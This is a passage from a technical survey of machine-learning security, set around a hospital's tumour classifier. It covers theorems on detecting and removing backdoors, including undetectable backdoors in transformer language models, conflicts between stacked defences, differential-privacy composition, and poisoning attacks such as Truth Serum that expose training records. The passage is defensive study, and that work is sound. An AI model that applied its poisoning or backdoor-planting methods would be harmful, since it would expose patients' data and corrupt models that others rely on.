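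2. The challenger draws a random scan x* from the population. This is the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a classifier f* from F that gives x* the opposite label but disagrees with f on at most a share q of the population.
4. The challenger tosses a coin and gives the defender either f with a fresh random scan, or f* with x*.
5. The defender sees the classifier's full description, can draw more scans from the population, and guesses which pair he has.

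The attacker must commit to f before he sees the trigger x*. Suppose each classifier in F labels exactly one scan "tumour". If the attacker saw x* first, he could choose an f that flags x* and an f* that flags some other random scan. Whether the defender received f or f*, he would then see a classifier that flags one random scan, together with another random scan that it labels healthy, so he could do no better than guessing at random.

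With unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on the VC dimension of F, a measure of how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of scans to which classifiers in F can assign every possible pattern of labels. If each classifier reports a tumour when a shadow is wider than some threshold, the VC dimension is 1, because a single scan can get either label, but no threshold labels the narrower of two shadows a tumour and the wider one healthy. For classifiers that compare a weighted sum of 99 measurements with a threshold, the VC dimension is 100.

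Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best chance of winning is the larger of 1/2 and 1 − c · q · VC(F), where c is a constant. This chance can be close to 1 only if q is much smaller than 1/VC(F).

Suppose the VC dimension is 100 and q is one in a million. The defender draws about 200,000 scans, labels them with the delivered classifier, and uses them to predict the label of the suspicious scan. With probability at least 80%, f and f* agree on every scan in the sample, so the labels are the ones f would have given. He repeats this with new samples and raises the alarm if most predictions differ from the delivered classifier's label for the suspicious scan. With enough repetitions, he is wrong at most about 0.15% of the time. If q were one in a thousand, each sample could contain only about 200 scans, too few for the proof to guarantee anything.

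The attacker's side of the theorem is simpler. If the VC dimension is v, he picks v scans that F can label in every possible way, makes them the whole population, and chooses f's labels at random. Flipping the label of x* gives another labelling that was equally likely, so the defender can't detect the change. The flip changes a share q = 1/v of the population.

The defence in this proof takes exponential time. A fast defence exists if a fast algorithm can learn F, but none exists if F contains every program of moderate size, even against an f* that differs from f on a single input. The impossibility result assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs that behave identically.

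Defence can also be much faster than learning. Suppose F consists of decision trees with up to 1,000 leaves, the inputs are uniformly random bit strings, and q is 2⁻⁴⁰. Let x* reach a leaf at depth a in the honest tree and depth b in the backdoored one. The trees disagree on every input that follows both paths, which is at least 2^−(a+b) of all inputs, so a + b must be at least 40 and at least one of the two depths must be 20 or more. A random input has less than a 0.1% chance of reaching depth 20 in the honest tree. The defender can therefore evaluate the delivered tree once and raise the alarm if the input reaches depth 20.

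### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense* describes a procedure that the hospital can apply to the company's model without having to detect a backdoor. The procedure's output is essentially the same whichever accurate model the company delivered, so a backdoor can't affect it much. The output may still be wrong on some scans, but the company can't choose which ones.

The procedure requires the delivered model to be accurate on average, which the hospital can test with random labelled records. It also requires the true labels to follow a simple pattern, which the hospital has to assume. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no such procedure can work for every population.

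Suppose a patient's true risk score is close to a linear function of n measurements, and the company has corrupted the model's scores on 1% of possible records. To score a patient, the hospital does the following:

1. It draws two random records that lie on a straight line with the patient's record. It draws them so that each, taken alone, is uniformly distributed over all possible records.
2. It asks the model for both scores and extends the line through them to the patient's record.
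3. It repeats this many times and takes the median.

Each pair has at most a 2% chance of including a corrupted record, so the median is almost always based on uncorrupted scores. Smoothing fails here because it queries records near the patient's, where the company knows to put its corrupted answers.

However, extending a line magnifies small errors. Under the theorem, an error of δ/(20n) on most records can become an error of up to δ on the patient's. With 30 measurements, scores accurate to within 0.001 become accurate only to within 0.6, and the company can choose where the result falls in that range. If the noise in the true labels is harmless, a refined version removes this bias, and its error grows more slowly, like n^0.9. For polynomials of degree k, the error grows roughly like (nk²)^k, which is about 20 million for 30 measurements and degree 3.

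The correction itself needs no labelled records, whereas learning a linear score from scratch takes on the order of n. With 30 measurements, the hospital would do better to collect the records and train its own model.

Goldwasser and colleagues' method can replace the whole model when the inputs are yes-or-no. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parities, each of which records whether an even or odd number of inputs in some group is "yes". The method covers functions whose non-zero weights are all at least τ in size, such as shallow decision trees. Any sufficiently accurate model must put noticeable weight on the same parities, however the company trained it. The hospital identifies those parities by querying the model, then estimates their weights from its own labelled records. The model's squared error must be on the order of τ² or less. For a tree of depth 10, τ can be about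 1/500, which limits the error to a few parts in a million.

| | Undetectable backdoors | Christiano and colleagues | *Oblivious Defense* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the population | Theorem covers any population | Attacker | Nature, within a simple family |
| Who picks the attacked input | Attacker | Chance | Attacker |
| What the defender sees | Model only, by queries or in full | Full model and the suspicious input | Answers to queries, sometimes labelled records |
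| What the defender must do | Decide whether the model has a backdoor | Decide whether the input is a trigger | Give an answer that the attacker barely influences |

The positive and negative results are therefore compatible.

### A watermark, a defence or a transferable attack

These defences work for some classes of functions. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) proves that at least one of three things must exist for every learning task that is feasible within given computing limits. Let e be the error rate that a trained classifier can achieve.

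- A watermark is a backdoor that an owner plants to recognise copies of a model. The owner trains a classifier with an error rate of at most e and prepares a batch of queries that look like ordinary inputs. Anyone who has the classifier but much less computing power than the owner gets more than 2e of them wrong. Someone with as much power as the owner could answer them well.
- A defence is a way to train a classifier with an error rate of at most e and to screen the queries it receives. On any batch from an attacker, it either raises an alarm or makes errors on at most 7e of the queries. It rarely raises an alarm on ordinary inputs.
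- A transferable attack is a batch of ordinary-looking queries on which every defender with a given amount of computing power makes errors at a rate above 2e, whatever model he trains.

The computing limits are essential to the theorem. Let S be a bound on circuit size, which is roughly the number of computing steps.

| What exists | Who builds it, and with how much computing | Opponents it works against |
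|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Owner, S | Removers well below √S / log S |
| Defence | Defender, on the order of S | Attackers well below √S / log S |
| Transferable attack | Attacker, S | Defenders up to S |

If S is a trillion steps, √S / log S is about 25,000, ignoring constants. The formal version, restated in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025), requires that circuits of about that smaller size can learn the task, with e below 1/7. It guarantees one of the three only "with frequency 1/3" as the input size grows, not at every size.

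The proof sets up a game between an owner who plants watermarks and a remover who tries to answer the owner's queries correctly or notice that they are a test. Both may choose their strategies at random, so the game has an equilibrium. If the remover does well at equilibrium, his strategy is a defence that can screen queries to any classifier. If he does badly, the queries are a watermark if someone with the owner's computing power could answer them, and a transferable attack if nobody with that much power could.

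Głuch and colleagues draw a rule of thumb from the theorem. If an attacker can run for T steps, a defender who can run for about T² steps can build a defence whenever one exists under their assumptions. Against an attacker with 10²⁰ steps, the defender would use about 10⁴⁰.

Transferable attacks also exist for a task in which half of the inputs are encrypted. The attacker learns roughly where the boundary between the two labels lies, picks a point close to it, and encrypts the point. The defender gets such points wrong unusually often but can't tell them from other encrypted inputs. Every transferable attack implies a form of cryptographic hardness, so simple tasks don't have transferable attacks. If the VC dimension is bounded, a defence exists even against attackers with unlimited computing power. Some of these tasks also have watermarks that are secure against fast removers, so the three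 cases can overlap.

The theorem gives a hospital less protection than the word "defence" suggests. If the classifier errs on 4% of ordinary scans, such a defence may let an attacker raise that to 28% without triggering an alarm. The theorem also has the defender train the classifier, so the watermark is the relevant case for a hospital that buys its model. A buyer with much less computing power than the owner can't remove a backdoor that the owner can use to recognise copies.

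### How far the theorems reach

The black-box theorem covers any network in use today, but a hospital that has the weights can do more than query the network. The white-box theorem covers much simpler models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that this theorem requires a single layer with weights drawn from a known random distribution, and that Goldwasser and colleagues did not test it on any real architecture. In 2024, Kalavasis and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to arbitrary neural networks and language models, but their method relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which is still impractical.

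Two papers from 2026 move closer to deep networks. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* applies the idea to convolutional and transformer image classifiers. It also discusses a backdoor that an earlier team built into a transformer language model. No efficient inspector can trigger that backdoor, even with access to the weights, but the construction is not fully undetectable.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) claims that a trainer can plant backdoors that no inspector can detect, even with unlimited computing power. An inspector who sees the weights and has unlimited time could search every small change to a scan for one that flips the label, so he would notice if backdoored networks had such changes more often than honestly trained ones. If the claim holds, honestly trained networks must therefore have them just as often. The dishonest trainer's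 advantage is that the key lets him find them quickly.

All these constructions need more control than a clinic has if it only poisons labels, because a defender can then learn to recognise the trigger from as many labelled examples of it as the attacker used. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves this.

The defences' guarantees are also too limited for modern networks. If the VC dimension of a network like ResNet-50 is at least as large as its 25.6 million parameters, the guarantee of Christiano and colleagues covers only backdoors that affect far fewer than one scan in 25 million. Even then, their general defence would take exponential time. *Oblivious Defense* assumes that the input distribution is known (uniform in the results above) and that the true labels follow a simple formula. Nobody has shown that medical scans satisfy either condition.

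## Combining defences built for different attackers

Each defence so far covers one attacker, or two at most, so a hospital that faces more might install several. The proof or test behind each defence covers only the attackers it was built for, so the defence may help a different attacker or stop another defence from working.

### Robust training can expose patients

Training a model to resist evasion can make membership inference easier. In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) trained networks with six defences against l∞ changes, three empirical and three with certificates, and then ran membership attacks on them. In the basic attack, the attacker guesses that an image was in the training set if the model's confidence in its true label is above a threshold. In a second attack, the attacker first alters the image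 to fool the model, as an evader would, and then applies the threshold to the altered image.

All six methods increased the leakage. The table gives the best attack's advantage against ordinary training and against whichever empirical method leaked most.

| Images | Ordinary training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Yale Face (photographs of 38 people) | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.14 | 0.29 |
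| CIFAR-10 | 0.15 | 0.51 |

Song and colleagues picked the threshold that worked best on the images they tested. A real attacker would have to estimate it and might do slightly worse.

The second attack works because robust training makes the model stable around the training images, but much of that stability does not carry over to new images. After standard adversarial training, the CIFAR-10 network correctly labelled 96% of altered training images but only 47% of altered test images. An attacker who answers "member" whenever the network labels an altered image correctly therefore has an advantage of 0.49. This attack is useless against the ordinary network, which mislabels every altered image.

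The amount of leakage depends on the training method as well as on the robustness it achieves. Another empirical method, which penalises changes in the model's output, did equally well on altered test images but got only 76% of altered training images right. The best attack's advantage against it was 0.34 instead of 0.51.

An attacker can also use certificates, by running the certifier on a patient's scan and treating the worst-case confidence it computes as evidence that the scan was in the training data. The largest increase Song and colleagues report is 4.5 times the ordinary advantage, on the face images. The empirical methods reached at most 3.2 times on those images, so the 4.5 figure must come from a provably robust network.

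### Overfitting and memorisation as common causes

Duddu, Szyller and Asokan conjecture that side effects like this come from overfitting and memorisation. They measure overfitting as the gap between a model's accuracy on its training data and on new data. Memorisation concerns a single record, and its score is

Pr[correct label when the record is in the training set] − Pr[correct label when it is not]

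If a model recognises a patient's very rare tumour 90% of the time with her scan in the training set and 15% of the time without it, the scan's memorisation score is 0.75. For a common tumour, the score might be 0.01. More training data reduces overfitting, while more parameters tend to increase both overfitting and memorisation. Memorisation also rises when some classes have very few examples, and memorised records tend to lie close to the decision boundary.

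The framework predicts a defence's side effect on another attack from how the defence changes the factors that attack depends on. For example, robust training widens the difference between a model's behaviour on training records and on other records. Membership inference depends on that difference, so the framework predicts more leakage, as Song and colleagues found.

A less obvious pair is private training and watermarking, which helps an owner prove model theft. Suppose the owner watermarks a model by training it to give a chosen answer to images with a white square. The model has to memorise these images, and private training limits memorisation. By the same algebra as the membership bound, the memorisation score for one record can't exceed 0.46 when ε = 1 for removing a record. Under the framework, private training should therefore weaken the watermark and make theft harder to prove.

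Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024) report in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* that experiments by Szyller and Asokan support this. Private training weakened watermarks that relied on backdoors, but a different kind, which marks a dataset with faint changes to its images, survived. The framework can also explain this exception, because the marked images resemble ordinary ones and so are not outliers that the model must memorise.

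It does not prove either result. An owner who marks 6,000 of 60,000 images relies on all the marked images together, and group privacy multiplies ε by 6,000, which leaves no useful bound. The framework suggests the direction of a side effect, but its size has to come from experiments.

### A flowchart for pairs of defences

A hospital with ten defences to choose from would have 45 pairs to test. One simple rule is to use at most one defence at each stage: before training, during it and after it. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan propose a more careful check called Def\Con, which needs no experiments. Given an earlier defence and a later one, it goes like this:

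1. Do both act at the same stage? If so, go to step 2. If not, go to step 3.
2. Does the later defence change the whole model or all the training data? If so, predict a conflict, because it will probably overwrite the earlier one. If not, predict that they are compatible.
3. Does the earlier defence make use of an attack, as a watermark makes use of a backdoor? If not, predict that they are compatible. If so, go to step 4.
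4. Does the later defence stop that attack, on purpose or as a side effect? If so, predict a conflict. If not, predict that they are compatible.

Suppose the hospital watermarks its classifier with white squares, then fine-tunes the last layers on clean scans to remove any backdoor a clinic may have planted. Def\Con predicts a conflict because the two defences act at different stages and the watermark is itself a backdoor, which fine-tuning is meant to remove. In an experiment on Fashion-MNIST, fine-tuning cut the share of marked images that triggered the watermark from 99.9% to 10.2%, about the same as in a network without a watermark.

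Def\Con correctly predicted whether two defences would conflict for seven of eight pairs that earlier researchers had tested. It wrongly predicted a conflict for the dataset watermark that survived private training, because the flowchart has no step for checking whether the marked images are outliers. One of the seven successes is doubtful. That pair combines private and fair processing of the data before training. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan count both as local changes, although their definition of a global change gives private or fair synthetic data as an example. If they had counted both as global, step 2 would have wrongly predicted a conflict.

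They then tested 30 new pairs of defences on Fashion-MNIST and on UTKFace, a set of face photographs that the model sorts by age. For each pair, they compared each defence's own measure, such as accuracy under attack, with its value when that defence was used alone. They counted a decline in any measure on either dataset as a conflict.

Def\Con was right about 27 of the 30 pairs, only five more than a rule that always answered "compatible", because 22 pairs were compatible. It caught five of the eight real conflicts. The average of its success rates on compatible and conflicting pairs was 81%, compared with 36% for the one-per-stage rule. Retuning the defences removed one of the three missed conflicts and raised the average to 86%.

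The other two missed conflicts remained after retuning. In one, pruning an adversarially trained network to remove backdoors lowered its accuracy under attack from 77% to 46% on Fashion-MNIST and from 37% to zero on UTKFace. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan suspect that the same parameters store the backdoor and the robustness. The flowchart can't detect this conflict, because adversarial training doesn't use an attack in the sense of step 3.

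None of these tests included a pair for which step 2 predicts a conflict. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan left out the ten pairs in which both defences act during training, including adversarial training with private training. Def\Con predicts a conflict for that pair, although DP-CERT achieves both guarantees by modifying the training algorithm.

When there are three or more defences, Def\Con checks them in pairs. This can miss a conflict even if the verdict on every pair is correct. Suppose a tumour's score is 5 above the detection threshold and each of three defences lowers it by 2. Any two defences leave the score 1 above the threshold, but all three put it 1 below, so the model misses the tumour.

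Duddu, Zhang and Asokan tested six combinations, each of three defences that were compatible according to Def\Con, and report that they worked, but the evidence is weak. One combination used adversarial training, a watermark in the service's answers, and explanations that show how much each pixel contributed to an answer. On Fashion-MNIST, the explanations had an error of 0.96, compared with 0.12 when used alone. Two other combinations have identical Fashion-MNIST results to the last digit, although one removes backdoors by fine-tuning and the other by pruning, so at least one set of figures is probably a copying error.

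### Testing hundreds of combinations

In *Landseer*, Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) tested combinations of defences directly instead of predicting the outcome. They began with 35 published defences. Eleven had no public code, four didn't suit image data, and six had unfixable bugs. They put 11 of the 14 that ran properly into a common pipeline and tried over 700 combinations on CIFAR-10 with a small network.

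The researchers compared each combination with and without a given defence to find out how that defence affected the others. They ignored changes of under 2% in any measure, called changes of 2% to 5% moderate, and called larger ones severe. When several combinations showed the same problem, they attributed it to the smallest one.

They compared 15 pairs with earlier work and found conflicts in eight. Def\Con had predicted no conflict in four of these. One was adversarial training followed by backdoor removal, where Duddu, Zhang and Asokan had also found a conflict in their experiments. The others were adversarial training with fingerprinting, adversarial training with explanations, and private training with fingerprinting. Both fingerprinting pairs were among Def\Con's seven successes on known pairs, so its score depends partly on whose experiments one accepts. The disagreement about explanations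 may only reflect how conflicts are counted. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan found that adversarial training raised the explanation error from 0.12 to 0.22 on Fashion-MNIST but lowered it on UTKFace, and they counted the pair as compatible.

In Sharma and colleagues' results, the stage at which a defence was applied mattered. Removing backdoors after training conflicted with adversarial training, but removing outliers from the data before training improved the measures for both defences. The order of the defences sometimes mattered too. When outlier removal and a watermark were the only defences, both applied before training, either could come first. Once adversarial training or a later backdoor removal was added, it was better to remove the outliers first, which tests of outlier removal and watermarking alone would not have shown.

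Some of the findings may be noise. Sharma and colleagues report that defences applied before or during training interfered with others in more than 95% of combinations. But when reproducing published defences, they accepted a 3% deviation from the original results as normal variation between runs, which is more than the 2% they count as interference. They also found that adding fingerprinting or explanations to some large combinations improved accuracy under attack by more than 5%. Neither method changes the model, so the likely causes are variation between runs or a fault in the pipeline.

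The privacy tests used ε = 50. At that value, the definition lets one patient's record change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹, so the tests are weak evidence about combinations with a meaningful privacy guarantee. Sharma and colleagues also assume that combining attacks does not create a new kind of attack that the combined defences miss. Like Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, they measure each defence against its own attacker. Their results are therefore evidence about a union guarantee, and a combination that passed their tests could still fail if a clinic and a client attacked in the same run.

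### Additions that keep a privacy proof

For differential privacy, the hospital can settle many of these questions without an experiment. The post-processing property covers anything it does to a privately trained model without looking at the patients' records again. Let M be the training algorithm and g the later procedure, and let g⁻¹(O) be the set of models that g turns into an outcome in O. If D and D′ differ in one record, then

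Pr[g(M(D)) ∈ O] = Pr[M(D) ∈ g⁻¹(O)]
≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ g⁻¹(O)] + δ
= e^ε · Pr[g(M(D′)) ∈ O] + δ

The middle step is the definition of differential privacy applied to the set g⁻¹(O). If g uses random numbers, the inequality holds for each possible draw and therefore on average. The proof does not depend on what g does, so it also covers future defences.

Differential privacy's post-processing guarantee holds only if the later step, g, does not use the training records. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan therefore go too far when they state that combining differential privacy with another defence causes no additional privacy loss, whether that defence acts before or after it. Their method of removing backdoors fine-tunes the model on a tenth of the training set. If the hospital did this after private training without adding noise, the final model could memorise those patients' scans, and the original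 ε would no longer bound its privacy loss.

If the later procedure uses the records but is also differentially private, with parameter ε₂, the hospital can add the two parameters. With δ = 0, changing one record multiplies the probability of any particular model by at most e^ε, and the probability of any later result given that model by at most e^(ε₂). The joint probability of the model and the result is therefore multiplied by at most e^(ε + ε₂). For example, private training at ε = 1 followed by private fine-tuning at ε₂ = 0.5 has a total ε of 1.5.

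Changes to the data before training need a different argument. If changing one patient's record alters at most c records in the processed dataset, then by group privacy ε rises to at most cε. Resizing each scan separately gives c = 1, but removing outliers can give a much larger c. Suppose the hospital deletes every scan whose brightness is far from the average. One extremely bright scan could shift the average enough to change whether 199 others are kept. Then c is 200, and the bound on ε rises from 0.1 to 20.

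The table applies these rules to a model trained with parameter ε, taking δ = 0.

| Addition | Privacy parameter afterwards |
|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing of uploaded scans | ε |
| Altering a few of the service's answers at random, as a watermark | ε |
| Pruning the network using only public scans | ε |
| Adding a fixed set of marked public scans before training | ε |
| Removing outliers before training | Up to cε |
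| Private fine-tuning on patients' scans | ε + ε₂ |
| Fine-tuning on patients' scans without noise | No guarantee |
| Explaining answers by showing the most influential training scans | No guarantee |

Robust training can keep the privacy proof if the private algorithm clips the combined gradient from each patient's original and altered scans, as DP-CERT does with its noisy copies. The extra leakage that Song and colleagues found would then stay within the limit set by ε. At ε = 1, for example, no attack could have an average advantage above 0.46, so the 0.51 they measured on CIFAR-10 could not be typical of training with this guarantee.

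The property protects only the privacy guarantee. Pruning with public scans leaves ε unchanged but may destroy a watermark, and certificates issued for the old network do not apply to the pruned one. The hospital should therefore compute certificates for the model it will deploy, after making all other changes.

### What a theorem for other defences would have to assume

A similar theorem is possible for attackers who push the same answer in the same direction. Let s(D, x) be the amount by which a scan's tumour score exceeds the threshold when the hospital trains on data D. Suppose that poisoning lowers s by at most a, and that altering a scan lowers it by at most b. If D′ is the poisoned data and x′ the altered scan, then

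s(D, x) − s(D′, x′) = [s(D, x) − s(D, x′)] + [s(D, x′) − s(D′, x′)] ≤ b + a

The model therefore still finds the tumour if the original margin is more than a + b. This joint guarantee depends on several assumptions.

The poisoning bound has to hold at every scan the client could submit, a condition the two certificates in the earlier missed-tumour example did not meet. Both bounds also have to hold for the system with every defence installed. If the hospital adds pruning to the training procedure, the proof of the old value of a does not cover the new procedure, and someone has to prove the bound again.

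The two bounds must use the same unit. The formula uses the tumour score, and PECAN uses votes. Bounds that hold only with high probability also need an assumption about what the attackers know. If an attacker learns a defence's random noise before he acts, a bound averaged over that noise no longer limits him.

The harms from a missed tumour and a leaked record cannot be measured in the same unit. When two defences address such different harms, each guarantee would have to hold whatever the other defence does within stated rules. Differential privacy's guarantee holds under any later procedure that does not use the records again. A comparable rule for robustness would have to limit how much a later defence can change the model's scores. For example, if pruning lowered no score by more than 1, every scan with a certified margin above 1 would keep its label under the same attacks. But that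 limit would have to hold for every scan an attacker could alter, in its altered form, and testing on ordinary scans cannot establish this.

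## Attackers who share what they learn

A proof that assumes an attacker has limited information may fail if a second attacker tells him more. Duddu and colleagues divide such collusion into two kinds. In train-test collusion, one attacker poisons the training data so that another's attack on the finished model works better. In test-time collusion, both attack the finished model, and one passes on what he has learned. For example, an attacker may upload thousands of altered scans before one fools the classifier, then discard the classifier's answers to the rest. A second attacker who wants to copy the classifier could buy those answers or share the cost of getting them.

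Duddu and colleagues collected 28 papers on train-test collusion and 12 on test-time collusion. In the two poisoning papers described next, a single attacker forges records and later queries the model, but a clinic and a client who agree on a plan beforehand can do the same.

### Forged records that expose a patient

*Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) extended the membership game by letting the attacker add records before training. Suppose the hospital labels each scan by taking a majority vote among the five most similar training scans. An attacker has a copy of a patient's scan, which shows a tumour, and wants to know whether that scan is in the training set. He contributes four copies of the scan, two labelled "tumour" and two labelled "no tumour", plus a slightly altered copy labelled "no tumour". After training, he uploads the scan.

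If the patient's own record is in the training set, it joins the four exact copies, and "tumour" wins by three votes to two. If not, the altered copy takes the fifth place, and "no tumour" wins by three to two. The attack fails only if another training scan is closer to the patient's scan than the altered copy is. Tramèr and colleagues also prove that, for some records, an attacker who cannot poison the data does no better than chance. For those records, five forged scans raise the attacker's advantage from 0 to 1.

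Neural networks have no exact ties to break, so the attack on them turns the patient's record into an outlier. The attacker adds copies of the scan, all with the same wrong label. These lower the model's confidence in the correct label, so the presence of the one correctly labelled record then makes a large difference. For one picture of a ship in CIFAR-10, the model's confidence in the right label was above 99.9% whether or not the picture was in the training set. After 16 mislabelled copies were added, it was between 0.4% and 28.5% when the picture was in the set and at most 2.4% when it was not. Adding correctly labelled copies would not have helped the attacker, because the model's confidence would then have been high in both cases.

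With eight mislabelled copies per image, the attack identified 59% of the images that were in the training set and wrongly flagged 0.1% of those that weren't. Without poisoning, it identified 7%. Eight copies are 0.03% of the training set, but Tramèr and colleagues attacked 250 images at once to save computing time, so their training sets contained far more mislabelled copies than an attack on one image would need. They got similar results when they targeted 50 images.

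Poisoning raises the risk most for ordinary patients, who are otherwise the least exposed. Among the 5% of images whose membership was hardest to infer, four mislabelled copies raised the share of members identified from 0.1% to 43%. Poisoning made little difference for the easiest 5%, where the attack without poisoning already identified 73% of members.

Poisoning also reduces the computation the attack needs. The best membership attacks use shadow models, which the attacker trains to imitate the target and see how it would behave with and without a given record. The attack above used 128 shadow models. With 16 mislabelled copies, an attacker with no shadow models could still identify 43% of members by using one confidence threshold for every image.

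An attacker who contributes more of the training data can expose all the other contributors at once. When one of two parties supplied half the training data and gave all its records the same label, the error rate of membership inference on the other party's records fell by a factor of eight. Secure multi-party computation, which lets two hospitals train a model together without showing each other their data, does not prevent this attack, because a dishonest hospital can follow the protocol and still choose what data to put in.

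### Forged records that reveal a population

*Property Inference from Poisoning* (Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar, 2021) shows how an attacker can use forged records to learn about the whole training set. Suppose a clinic wants to know whether 30% or 70% of the other clinics' patients smoke. It supplies 1,000 of the 10,000 training records, all of typical smokers, and labels every one "tumour". Among smokers with a certain type of hard-to-read scan, 37% actually have a tumour.

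If 30% of the honest patients smoke, there are 2,700 honest smokers to 1,000 forged ones. The share of "tumour" labels among smokers with this type of scan is (1,000 + 0.37 × 2,700)/3,700, or 54%. If 70% smoke, there are 6,300 honest smokers, and the share is (1,000 + 0.37 × 6,300)/7,300, or 46%. An accurate classifier therefore predicts "tumour" in the first case and "no tumour" in the second. The clinic, or a client it has told, can upload such scans and tell from the labels alone whether 30% or 70% of the honest patients smoke.

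Chase and colleagues' theorem generalises this example. Suppose that, on both clean and poisoned data, the training algorithm gets within a small margin of the lowest possible error with probability at least 1 − β. If enough patients have both the property and a label whose uncertainty is in the required range, the attacker identifies the correct population with probability at least 1 − 2β. The theorem guarantees this minimum chance of success against any sufficiently accurate classifier, whereas most theorems in this field limit the attacker.

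It can require very high accuracy. In the example, if one patient in ten is a smoker with that type of scan, the classifier's error has to be within about 0.2 percentage points of the lowest possible. A less accurate classifier could get all those scans wrong with little effect on its average error.

The experiments suggest that the attack works without such accuracy. Chase and colleagues trained income classifiers on census records and spam filters on emails from the company Enron. An attacker who forged 9% to 10% of the data was right more than 90% of the time when choosing between two possible values for the share of records with a given property. The properties included race, gender and, for emails, a negative tone. The researchers also added a random yes-or-no field unrelated to the task. On this field, an earlier attack that could read all the model's weights but not poison its data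 did barely better than chance, while the poisoning attack was almost always right.

### Predicting which attacks help each other

Duddu and colleagues list what each attack changes and what it depends on to predict which other attacks can be combined. Poisoning can add rare cases to the training data and increase the differences in the model's behaviour across datasets or demographic groups. Attacks on a trained model can give the attacker better data of his own, knowledge of the training population, or shadow models that match the target more closely in behaviour or architecture.

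Take a rival who extracts the hospital's classifier and a client who wants to know the share of women in the training data. The guideline works like this:

1. List what the rival's attack improves. Successful extraction produces a model that behaves like the target, and it may reveal the architecture.
2. List what helps the client. He trains shadow models on datasets with different shares of women and learns to tell them apart. This works better if they resemble the target in behaviour and architecture.
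3. Cross out anything the client already has. If he has the hospital's weights, he does not need the rival.
4. Compare what is left. If the rival improves something the client needs, predict that collusion helps. If he makes it worse, predict that it does not. If the lists have nothing in common, draw no conclusion.

Here the prediction is that collusion helps, unless the client has the weights.

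The guideline also agrees with the earlier papers, but this is weak evidence because the guideline almost never predicts failure. Duddu and colleagues list 37 pairs of attacks and predict that collusion helps in 36 of them. They found the papers partly by searching for phrases such as "poisoning increases" with the name of another attack, which is more likely to find successes than failures. They also list attribute inference as helping distribution inference, although their tables show no factor that the two share, so the guideline should have made no prediction.

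Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that their factors are correlations and may not be causes. They call the guideline a heuristic and offer no theoretical guarantees for it.

### Five experiments

The researchers tested five pairs of attacks that nobody had studied. The guideline predicts failure for only one, poisoning followed by extraction, on the grounds that poisoning adds rare cases, which a copy learns badly. The researchers added images with a white patch to the training data, then trained a copy on the target's answers. The table gives the results for 25,000 queries.

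| Images and share poisoned | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Answers on which they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 87.4% | 85.9% | 89.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 78.2% | 78.9% | 84.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 74.7% | 75.7% | 82.3% |
| CIFAR-100, none | 62.2% | 56.1% | 66.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 5% | 33.7% | 34.8% | 40.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 37.5% |

Poisoning hindered extraction, but the copies became less accurate mainly because the targets did. The drop in agreement between copies and targets is better evidence, though a badly damaged target may be harder to imitate for reasons unrelated to rare cases. The paper's text gives the poisoning rates as 0.05% to 0.2%, a hundredth of those listed with the results. The damage to the targets suggests that the higher figures are correct.

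In the experiment on extraction and distribution inference, the attacker had to decide which of two values was a demographic group's share of the target's training data. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over five runs.

| Shadow models | CelebA, 0.45 or 0.55 | CelebA, 0.475 or 0.525 | UTKFace, 0.45 or 0.55 | UTKFace, 0.475 or 0.525 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without querying the target | 70.0 | 55.0 | 55.0 | 45.5 |
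| Extracted, different architecture | 98.0 | 96.5 | 91.5 | 88.0 |
| Extracted, same architecture | 99.0 | 98.5 | 93.0 | 92.5 |

CelebA is a set of celebrity photographs. The rise from 45.5% to 92.5% on UTKFace is far larger than the variation between runs, but the experiment's design is unclear. The attack has to learn from shadow models with both shares, whereas copies of one target all come from a model with a single share. Duddu and colleagues do not explain how the copies represented both shares. If they extracted copies from several models whose shares they knew, their attacker had information that a real attacker would lack.

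The other three experiments began with data reconstruction. One attacker could see the model's gradients, as a server in federated learning can, and used them to reconstruct training images. He gave the images to a second attacker, who replaced 25%, 50% or 75% of his own data with them before training his shadow models.

The reconstructed images helped membership inference only slightly. On one set of CIFAR images, the share of members identified at a false-positive rate of 1% rose from 1.5% to 2.5% and then 3.5%, but fell to 2.1% when 75% of the data was reconstructed. On the other set, it started at 2.5% and never exceeded 2.8%, a gain of at most three images, since each test had 1,000 members. Duddu and colleagues suggest that errors in the reconstructed images build up as the attacker uses more of them. SSG's summary of the work, *Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2026),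 nevertheless rates the potential for collusion between these two attacks as high.

Attribute inference improved more steadily. Its score, where guessing would get 50%, rose from 69.3% to 74.0% on CelebA and from 62.9% to 67.4% on UTKFace. Distribution inference improved most. When the attacker had to decide whether the share of one sex was 0.5 or 0.9, accuracy rose from 63.4% to 87.7% on CelebA and from 60.3% to 75.3% on UTKFace. But as the paper describes this test, every target had a share of 0.5, so an attacker who always answered "0.5" would have scored 100%. The test does not measure how often the attack would be wrong about a target with a share of 0.9.

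### Collusion or just more queries?

In the extraction experiment, both attackers could query the target. The baseline attacker did not query it when training his shadow models, although he could have extracted the classifier himself. The comparison shows that extraction improves distribution inference, but not that the client needs a partner. A fair baseline would be the best attack the client could carry out alone with his own queries.

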